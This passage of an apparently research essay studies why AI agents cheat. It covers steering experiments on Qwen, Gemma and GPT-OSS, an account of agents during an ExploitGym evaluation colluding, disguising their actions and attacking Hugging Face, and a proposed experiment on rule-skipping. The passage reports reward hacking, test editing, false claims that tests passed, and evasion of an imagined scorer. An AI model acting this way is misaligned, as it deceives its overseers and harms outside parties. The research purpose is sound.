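This is a dose-response design applied to a state inside the model. At a dose of −0.25, a direction for task badness reduced cheating to 39%, one for desperation to 64% and one for nostalgia to 83%, while a random direction had no effect. Because even the nostalgia direction reduced cheating, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model's mood in general.

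At moderate strengths, steering mainly changed how long Qwen kept trying honest fixes. Without steering, the runs that cheated did so at a median of turn 45. With steering at −0.25, the runs that still cheated did so at turn 62, and the others submitted honest fixes until they ran out of attempts.

The results at the two largest negative doses don't show that the model became more honest. At −0.5, it claimed in 13 of 20 runs that a test had passed, even just after receiving a message that the test had failed. In runs without cheating, the share of replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradictory tests fell from 99% at −0.25 to 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. If the model treats a failed test as passed, it has no reason to cheat. At −0.5 it still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 runs, because treating a test as passed does no harm when it has passed. A standard test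 of ability would therefore miss the problem.

The doses are also much larger than natural changes in the signal. A dose of 0.25 is about ten times the rise before cheating. On the first task, each step of 0.125 from zero down to −0.375 lowered the log-odds of cheating by about 1.9. If smaller doses have proportionally smaller effects, the natural rise would add about 0.35 to the log-odds, enough to raise the cheating rate from 50% to 59%. This estimate is rough because the researchers steered only one layer, which they believe understates the natural effect. They conclude that the signal probably accounts for only part of naturally occurring cheating.

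#### Results in other models

Gemma 4 31B behaved somewhat like Qwen on an impossible programming task. Its cheating rate rose from 42% to 56% when the researchers steered it slightly towards task badness, and fell to 20% when they steered it more strongly away. Steering had no clear effect on a second task, in which Gemma wrote a business document that a reviewer always rejected and could cheat by copying a competitor's version. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that this is because task badness drives only deliberate cheating, and the instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the competitor's file. But in most of the runs where Gemma cheated, it opened the file after at most one rejection, so few failures had accumulated by then.

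GPT-OSS-20B fits the account less well. It was given programming problems that it could solve honestly or by calling a forbidden function that gives the answer. Its task badness was equally high in runs where it cheated and runs where it failed honestly. Subtracting the task badness direction reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't raise cheating, and one of two random directions reduced cheating to 1 run in 146. That random direction seemed to make the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly. Under the study's pre-registered rule, the drop to 4.0% therefore did not count as specific to task badness.

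#### Failure and price

For Qwen at least, the study suggests a cause that the log-odds formula leaves out. In that formula, compliance cost depends on the remaining work and its chance of success, so past failures matter only if they change the agent's estimate of that chance. Suppose the company's record system crashes during nine checks in a row, then an engineer repairs it and tells the agent. The tenth check again takes two minutes. An agent that compared only the costs of its options would have no more reason to skip this check than before the crashes, but an agent affected by accumulated failure might skip it anyway.

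The steering results partly support this distinction. At moderate steering strengths in either direction, Qwen wrote just as often that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but its cheating rate changed greatly. Subtracting a direction for impossibility had a smaller effect than subtracting task badness. When the researchers split task badness into an emotional part and a part about the state of the task, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the other part reduced it only to 70%. Task badness therefore seems to affect cheating through more than an estimate that honest work is unlikely to succeed. However, what the model writes about its chances may differ from whatever estimate guides its choice.

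The experiment gives another reason to distrust stated explanations. When Qwen edited a test, it gave the same kind of reason at −0.25 as at +0.25, such as a typo in the test. At +0.25 it wrote more often that it was stuck, but its stated reason for the edit didn't reflect the researchers' change.

### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident can show whether the suspected causes also occur outside small experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

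#### Accounts of the motive

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reaches the somewhat different conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked and cared less about stealing answers.

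The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the intended flaws. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents were responding to a specification they had inferred, which was stricter than the real one. If they had known the real one, they could have submitted the flags, which would still have been cheating, but they would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

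*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares these accounts with Hugging Face's inference that the agents were looking for reference solutions. The paper notes that OpenAI also reported that most agents already had the correct flag. It concludes that the evidence doesn't establish a single motive, which seems right, since hundreds of agents took part and may have had different reasons.

Some of those reasons don't fit any of the three explanations. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments, which looks like a sacrifice of score. But the agents who recruited them often chose agents with little budget left, or argued that the recruits had already lost their chance of a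 valid score, so the recruits may have thought they had little to lose.

The reasoning may be more candid here than in other settings, because the agents put much effort into disguising their recorded actions but little into disguising their reasoning. However, Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, and they describe those systems as often unreliable.

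#### Several causes at once

OpenAI's review found evidence for all three explanations. Some training tasks had rewarded cheating, which is reward misspecification. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it and received a positive reward. Cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, as we would expect if optimisation was strengthening it, but the agents may also have become better at finding exploits.

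Difficulty seems to have mattered as well. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Part of this gap may arise because an agent that can't finish a task keeps working and has longer to find the message board. OpenAI found that participation also rose with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed.

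The surrounding software and instructions also made a large difference. In later tests on the same benchmark, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's tools and system prompt. The model's training was the same in both cases, so training alone can't explain how often the behaviour occurs. But the tools and instructions changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

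#### Why one event cannot divide the blame

If the attack could not have happened without each of the impossible tasks, the habits learned in training and the shared message board, then removing any one would have prevented it, and the whole attack could be attributed to each. The incident doesn't show what would have happened with only one of them removed. It also doesn't provide 700 independent observations, because the agents read one another's messages and joined a common project. A few different early messages might have changed how hundreds of agents behaved. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence about rewards and optimisation comes only from OpenAI.

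Controlled replications can supply some of the missing comparisons. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the start of the incident with control conditions and a group in which half the agents couldn't finish their tasks. Stuck agents asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. This supports the view that impossible tasks contributed to the first step, but it doesn't show that they were enough to produce an attack.

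*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a much larger study, with 17 pre-registered experiments and 20,111 agents. Every agent worked on programming tasks with a faulty test and an explicit rule against bypassing it, and could stop and explain the problem. Comparing many separate groups can show how cheating spreads between agents. But none of the tasks could be passed honestly, so the experiments can't show how agents respond when following the rule merely takes longer.

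## How an experiment could separate the three explanations

No published study appears to vary the cost of compliance, the amount of training and the score separately in the same agent. The filing case is simple enough for such an experiment. The design proposed here, which nobody has yet run, would test every combination of three check times, three amounts of training and two scores, for a total of 18 conditions. Experimenters would repeat the training several times with different *seeds*, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the order of its training tasks.

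### The task and the scores

In each run, the agent writes and files one inspection report in a simulated office. The prompt includes an instruction to run a check before filing, and a status page shows how long the check will take. The agent can file the report without running the check. Writing the report advances a simulated clock by two minutes, and running the check advances it by another two, four or six.

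When the score leaves out the rule, a correctly written report earns ten points, minus half a point for every minute taken. An unchecked report earns nine points, and a checked one earns eight, seven or six, depending on how fast the check is. Skipping the check therefore gains the agent one, two or three points.

When the score includes the rule, the agent also loses two points for skipping a check, so an unchecked report earns seven. Compared with doing the check, skipping a two-minute check lowers the score by one point, skipping a four-minute check leaves it unchanged, and skipping a six-minute check raises it by one point. Stronger optimisation should therefore reduce violations when the check takes two minutes. The penalty is deliberately too small to remove the advantage of skipping the six-minute check.

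During training, the agent encounters all three check times in random order so that it can learn to treat them differently. After training ends, experimenters test copies of the agent at each check time.

The filing agent should learn about the score from the rewards it receives in training, so the prompt is the same under both scores and doesn't mention points. Mentioning them could change how the agent understands the rule, as a sentence about a small fine seemed to do for some models in the toner study. Stated rewards can also have too little effect. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that promising language models money in the prompt didn't significantly affect their accuracy.

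Suppose the starting model skips 12% of checks and training works as in the log-odds formula. An agent that responds only to the score would then skip checks at these rates:

| Score | Training | 2-minute check | 4-minute check | 6-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule left out | Light | 18% | 27% | 38% |
| Rule left out | Medium | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Rule left out | Heavy | 50% | 88% | 98% |
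| Rule included | Light | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| Rule included | Medium | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| Rule included | Heavy | 2% | 12% | 50% |

Light, medium and heavy training correspond to β = 0.5, 1 and 2. The two-minute checks are the most informative. If training simply made the agent less obedient, the agent would skip more of these checks under both scores. If training makes the agent better at pursuing its score, the agent should skip fewer of them when the score includes the rule.

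That prediction could fail simply because the agent also earns points by skipping six-minute checks and carries the habit over to quick ones. A follow-up with a four-point penalty would remove this problem, because skipping would then lose points however long the check took.

#### A crossed design on finished models

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six finished models for manipulation in six environments. It used all 45 combinations of five instructions, ranging from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission, three incentives and three levels of difficulty. In a bargaining game, each player could claim a larger share of 100 tokens by overstating how much it valued them. The penalty for a false statement was 0, 80 or 250. A penalty of 80 made lying break even in the most unequal games, and a penalty of 250 made it unprofitable. The penalty affected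 lying about twice as much as the instructions did, and difficulty hardly affected it.

The difficulty setting in that study controlled how useful manipulation was, so it didn't measure the work that honesty required. The regression that Zaman and colleagues used to compare the three factors also has no interaction terms, so it can't show whether, for example, a penalty has a larger effect when manipulation is useful. The filing experiment would need those terms, because the log-odds formula predicts that training and cost reinforce each other.

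Their results are also a reason to test more than one task. A model's rank for manipulation in one environment barely predicted its rank in another, with an average rank correlation of 0.055 across the first five environments. Experimenters would need to repeat the filing experiment with a different kind of rule before drawing conclusions about agents in general.

### Changing only the cost

To make compliance take longer, experimenters increase how far the clock moves when the agent runs the check, but keep the formula that turns minutes into points the same. The agent gives a single command whether the check takes two minutes or six, so a slower check adds no opportunities to cheat or make a mistake. Existing tests that lengthened honest work did add such opportunities, which made their results hard to interpret.

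The chance of success also has to stay the same at every speed. Whether the check is fast or slow, it finds an error in one report in twenty, and the system corrects the error automatically. The check therefore serves a purpose, but a slow check is no more likely than a fast one to make the agent lose its ten points.

#### Slowing both routes

A slower check makes the honest route longer and also increases the time an agent saves by skipping the check. To separate these effects, experimenters can keep the check at two minutes and add four minutes to the filing form, which the agent must use on either route. An honest run then takes eight minutes, the same as with a six-minute check and an ordinary form, but skipping the check saves two minutes instead of six.

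If the agent responds to the relative time the check takes, it should skip the check as often as it does with a two-minute check. If long tasks make it careless or impatient, it should skip about as often as it does with a six-minute check.

#### A cost that the score leaves out

An agent might skip slow checks because they lower its score, or because it learned to avoid effort from its original training text. Experimenters can test this by training another group of agents with a score that ignores both the rule and the time spent on checks. Checked and unchecked reports then both earn nine points, though the status page still shows a wait of two, four or six minutes. If these agents still skip slow checks more often than quick ones, the score can't be the reason.

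A simulated wait may be a poor test of whether an agent has learned to avoid effort, since a language model writes no extra text while it waits. In another version, the agent would request two, four or six pages of records, again without losing points. The extra pages require real work but also create more chances for error, so experimenters would have to confirm that the agent completes the longer versions as reliably as the shorter ones when told to.

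Training can penalise effort even when the score doesn't. Some methods penalise long outputs, and many discount later rewards. Osei's cleaning robot, for example, was trained with rewards discounted by 5% per step, so a reward ten steps away kept only 60% of its value. The filing experiment should use neither a length penalty nor discounting, because either could make waiting lower the reward when it is meant to have no effect.

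Experimenters can confirm the reward for each route before training by running simple scripts that follow it. Osei did this with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt ended with an average sensor reading of 24.0, and the one that delivered dirt to the bin ended with 23.9. Despite these similar readings, the agent trained on the sensor alone learned to cover dirt. Covering takes one action, whereas delivery takes a sequence of actions that an agent choosing at random seldom completes. An agent may therefore be more likely to discover one route than another even when both earn the same reward.

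### Changing only the amount of training

Light, medium and heavy training can be three checkpoints of the same training run, so that they share a starting model, a score and a set of tasks. Pan and colleagues also varied optimisation by letting agents act more precisely or giving them more accurate observations, but those changes directly alter what an agent can do. More training can also improve skill, though experimenters can measure skill at each checkpoint.

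To test whether each checkpoint can complete both routes, experimenters would tell some copies to check the report before filing it and tell others to file it unchecked, with permission. A checkpoint should stay in the analysis only if it succeeds nearly every time on both routes and at every check time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which tests a method for preventing reward hacking, shows why this matters. It reports no hacking in short training runs, but notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

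The experiment should start with a model that has had as little reinforcement learning as possible. Wu and Tang chose models from late 2024 for this reason, describing them as the last generation before reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers became standard. A newer model might already have learned to take shortcuts or to avoid them, which could hide the effect of the experiment's training.

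#### Training when both routes pay the same

The agents whose clock stops during checks also serve as a control for the effects of training. They earn the same reward whether or not they break the rule, so any change in their violation rate during training must have a cause other than a difference in reward.

Research on random rewards suggests that such changes can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a maths test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

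Researchers disagree about the reason. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes one explanation, that a common limit on the size of training updates can favour answers the model already tends to give. It also notes that other researchers found no consistent benefit from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* lists another possibility, that Qwen had seen many of the test questions before. When given the first 60% of each question, Qwen could reproduce the rest for more than half of them.

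If training strengthens existing habits, an agent that starts by skipping 12% of checks could end up skipping fewer even though it received no extra reward for honesty. Without a comparison group whose agents receive the same reward whether or not they are honest, researchers might attribute this improvement to the score.

The agents given equal rewards must start from the same checkpoint as the others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model on identical outputs with identical random rewards, and the results differed.

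The report must also be hard enough to write that the agent sometimes fails. Many current training methods compare several attempts at the same task and don't update the agent if every attempt gets the same score. Occasional writing errors make the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the check, so agents that get the same reward whether or not they do the check are still trained.

### What the curves can show

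Three check times are enough to show whether agents skip checks more often when the checks take longer, but too few to show the shape of that relationship. Testing a trained agent takes much less compute than training one, so experimenters could test each checkpoint with checks of every length from one to eight minutes.

The slope of the curve, measured in log-odds, is the agent's cost-sensitivity, and it should grow with training if the agent responds to its score. A change in the score should only shift the curve sideways. The two-point penalty offsets four minutes of checking, so an agent trained with the penalty should skip six-minute checks as often as an equally trained agent without the penalty skips two-minute checks.

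The curve might instead have a threshold. For example, the agent might almost never skip a four-minute check but almost always skip a five-minute one. This would suggest that the agent compares the check's length with some limit, although that limit might come from its score or from habit.

A threshold in the amount of training may instead be the point at which the agent discovered that filing without the check earns more reward. Most of the models in *Countdown-Code* never made such a discovery. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, two of the combinations of dataset and planted bias produced no hacking.

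Experimenters can look for discovery by recording when each agent first earns points for an unchecked report. If the violation rate always jumps soon afterwards, whether at step 30 or step 300, discovery is the likely explanation. They should also plot each trained agent separately, because averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. If ten agents each switch from never skipping the check to always skipping it, one every 20 steps, their average violation rate rises steadily over 200 steps.

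#### Raising the cost and lowering it again

An agent that starts skipping a check because it takes too long may keep skipping it after it becomes quicker. To test this, each agent could file five reports in a row, with the earlier ones in memory, while the check takes two, four, six, four and then two minutes. The experimenters would compare how often agents skip the first and second four-minute checks. Another group would file five reports with a four-minute check every time, to show whether agents skip more as a session goes on even when the check's length stays the same.

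If skipping rises more between the second and fourth reports in the varying series than in the constant one, the slow check in the middle has had a lasting effect. Unlike the Wordle players that Roth and colleagues tested, the filing agent knows from the start how to break the rule, so learning about the exploit can't explain that effect.

The same test works during training. One group of agents would train on quick checks, then slow ones, then quick ones again, while a comparison group trained on quick checks throughout. If the first group skipped more quick checks at the end, training on slow ones would have left a habit that isn't explained by how long the checks now take. All other tests should use a single report and an empty memory.

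### Checking for misunderstanding and suspicion

Experimenters can test whether an agent understands the rule by showing copies of each checkpoint sample logs and asking which ones comply. In some logs, an agent checks the wrong report or files one before the result arrives. The copies that answer these questions shouldn't also file reports, because the questions would remind them of the rule.

Asking the agent about sample logs is better than relying on whether it mentions the rule before it acts, because the questions test whether it can apply the rule. Even a correct answer, though, doesn't show that the agent had the rule in mind while filing. Mentions are less reliable because a model's behaviour can change without a matching change in what it writes beforehand. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studied language models in sealed-bid auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what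 the item is worth to the bidder. One change to the instructions reduced the average error in their bids from 3.20 to 1.95, but their written plans showed no better understanding of the incentives.

The wording of the rule should vary as well. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a test with only one wording measures the effect of that wording. The experimenters could write ten versions of the sentence that tells the agent to run the check, and use each version equally often in all 18 conditions.

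Agents may also suspect that the office isn't real. If a six-minute check seems more artificial than a two-minute one, suspicion will rise with the length of the check and could explain a change in the violation rate. Experimenters can measure suspicion by counting how often the agent mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and by asking separate copies of the agent to rate how likely a transcript is to come from a test.

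Removing the suspicious runs could create a false effect. Suppose the agent would obey in half of all runs, and these are the runs in which it reasons carefully enough to notice something odd about a long wait. Excluding them would double the measured violation rate for six-minute checks even if the wait had no effect on behaviour. It would be better to analyse all the runs and add a group of agents that are told the office is simulated. If slow checks have the same effect in that group, differences in suspicion are unlikely to explain it.

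### What different results would mean

The table lists some possible results. "Equal pay" refers to the agents whose clock stops during checks.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Skipping rises equally with training under every score, including equal pay | Training weakens rule-following whatever it rewards |
| Skipping rises with training when the score leaves out the rule, but not with equal pay | Training reinforces a misspecified reward |
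| The agent skips slow checks more often before training, and equal-pay training doesn't change this | Learned effort-avoidance |
| Check time matters only after training, and only if the score charges for it | Score-seeking |
| Check time matters with equal pay, and matters more if the score charges for it | Both effort-avoidance and score-seeking |
| When the score includes the rule, training reduces skipping of two-minute checks and increases skipping of six-minute ones | All three causes together: strong optimisation, a penalty that is too small and a costly check |
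| Slowing the filing form increases skipping as much as slowing the check | The length of the task, not the relative price of honesty |
| Under the same score, some trained agents nearly always skip and others never do | Discovery, or other chance events in training |
| Agents skip often and also misjudge the sample logs | Misunderstanding of the rule |

When two causes act together, the sizes of their effects can show how much each contributes. Suppose that after heavy training, the equal-reward agents skip 12% of two-minute checks and 27% of six-minute ones, while the agents whose score penalises time and leaves out the rule skip 27% and 88%. The log-odds of skipping rise by about 1 in the equal-reward group and by about 3 in the other. Learned effort-avoidance would account for about a third of the second group's response to slow checks, and the score for the rest. This assumes that the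 two effects add up in log-odds, and that penalising time doesn't also change the agents' learned effort-avoidance.

The experimenters should report how the effect of the score on rule-breaking grows with training. The same subtraction can't show how much of the rule-breaking is due to training and how much is due to the score, because the effect of each depends on the level of the other.

### How many runs the experiment needs

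A pilot should first find check times at which the agent sometimes obeys and sometimes skips the check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a two-by-two experiment on incentives in which several kinds of task had a 100% success rate in every condition, so no incentive could have raised it.

Suppose the experimenters want to detect a difference between violation rates of 10% and 20%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of runs in each group is then

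n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.1 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.8] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

or about 200. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%.

Detecting an interaction takes more runs. Testing whether slowing the check matters more after heavy training means comparing two differences, which involves four violation rates instead of two, each with its own random error. If all four rates are between about 10% and 20%, detecting an interaction of ten percentage points requires around 400 runs per condition, or 7,200 for the 18 conditions.

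The exact number of runs needed depends on the violation rates. If a slow check leaves the rate at 10% after light training but raises it from 10% to 20% after heavy training, about 340 runs per condition are enough. If it raises the rate from 10% to 20% after light training and from 20% to 40% after heavy training, the experiment needs about 510 runs per condition. In the second case, the interaction nearly disappears when measured in log-odds, so the experimenters should choose their scale before they see the results.

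These calculations assume independent runs. If the model always chooses its most likely next word, repeating a task produces near-copies of one run. The experimenters should therefore use a different report each time and let the model choose its words with some randomness. The amount of randomness must be the same in all conditions, because it can affect the violation rate. Khalifa and colleagues found that one of their trained models hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely text and 85.0% when it sampled more freely.

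#### Why one trained model is not enough

Four hundred runs of one trained agent give a precise estimate of that agent's violation rate. But a claim about the effect of a score depends on how other agents trained the same way would behave, which those runs don't show.

Two agents can differ even if only the random seed changes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek and repeated the same training with three seeds. The average test scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. This was larger than every effect of data or training method they had been trying to interpret.

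They give a formula for the number of seeds that each group needs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. With the constants for 80% power, it is

seeds per group = 2 · [(1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ]²

For the 90% power they wanted, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 seeds per group to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They couldn't afford either. These seed counts are rough because they depend on a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which was estimated from only three seeds.

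Suppose the true violation rates of filing agents trained identically except for the random seed have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the experimenters train one agent with each score, the difference between the two agents' true rates has a standard deviation of about seven points from chance alone, however many times they test each agent. With 40 test runs per agent in each condition and a violation rate near 15%, sampling error raises the standard deviation of each agent's measured rate to about 7.5 points. Detecting a ten-point difference in violation rate between the scores then takes nine seeds per score.

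A reasonable plan is therefore to use ten seeds for each of the two main scores and ten for the equal-reward condition, or 30 training runs in total. With 40 test runs per agent, each condition has 400 test runs. When comparing scores, the experimenters should calculate one violation rate per agent and treat the ten agents, not the 400 runs, as the independent observations. Comparisons between check times or checkpoints need fewer seeds because every agent is tested at each one, so its general tendency to skip mostly cancels out. An interaction that involves the score may need more seeds.

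Reward hacking may vary between seeds by far more than five points. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a small model on programming problems with ten seeds. The model could see only one of the tests for each problem. Seven of the trained models ended up hacking, meaning they passed the visible test much more often than the full set. Two collapsed and solved almost nothing. The researchers classified the remaining one as honest, but it passed the visible test on only 8% of the problems and the full set on none.

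The gap between the two pass rates, a rough measure of hacking, had a standard deviation of about 45 points across these seeds. If filing agents varied as much, the formula would require more than 300 seeds per group to detect a ten-point difference and about 13 to detect a 50-point difference. With that much variation, an average violation rate would describe hardly any of the agents, so it makes more sense to count how many became habitual rule-breakers.

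Ten seeds are few even for that. When Jiang and colleagues added a penalty based on a detector of dishonest answers, the number of models that hacked fell from seven in ten to two in ten. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. If the pilot shows the same all-or-nothing behaviour, the experimenters should train more agents and run fewer tests on each.
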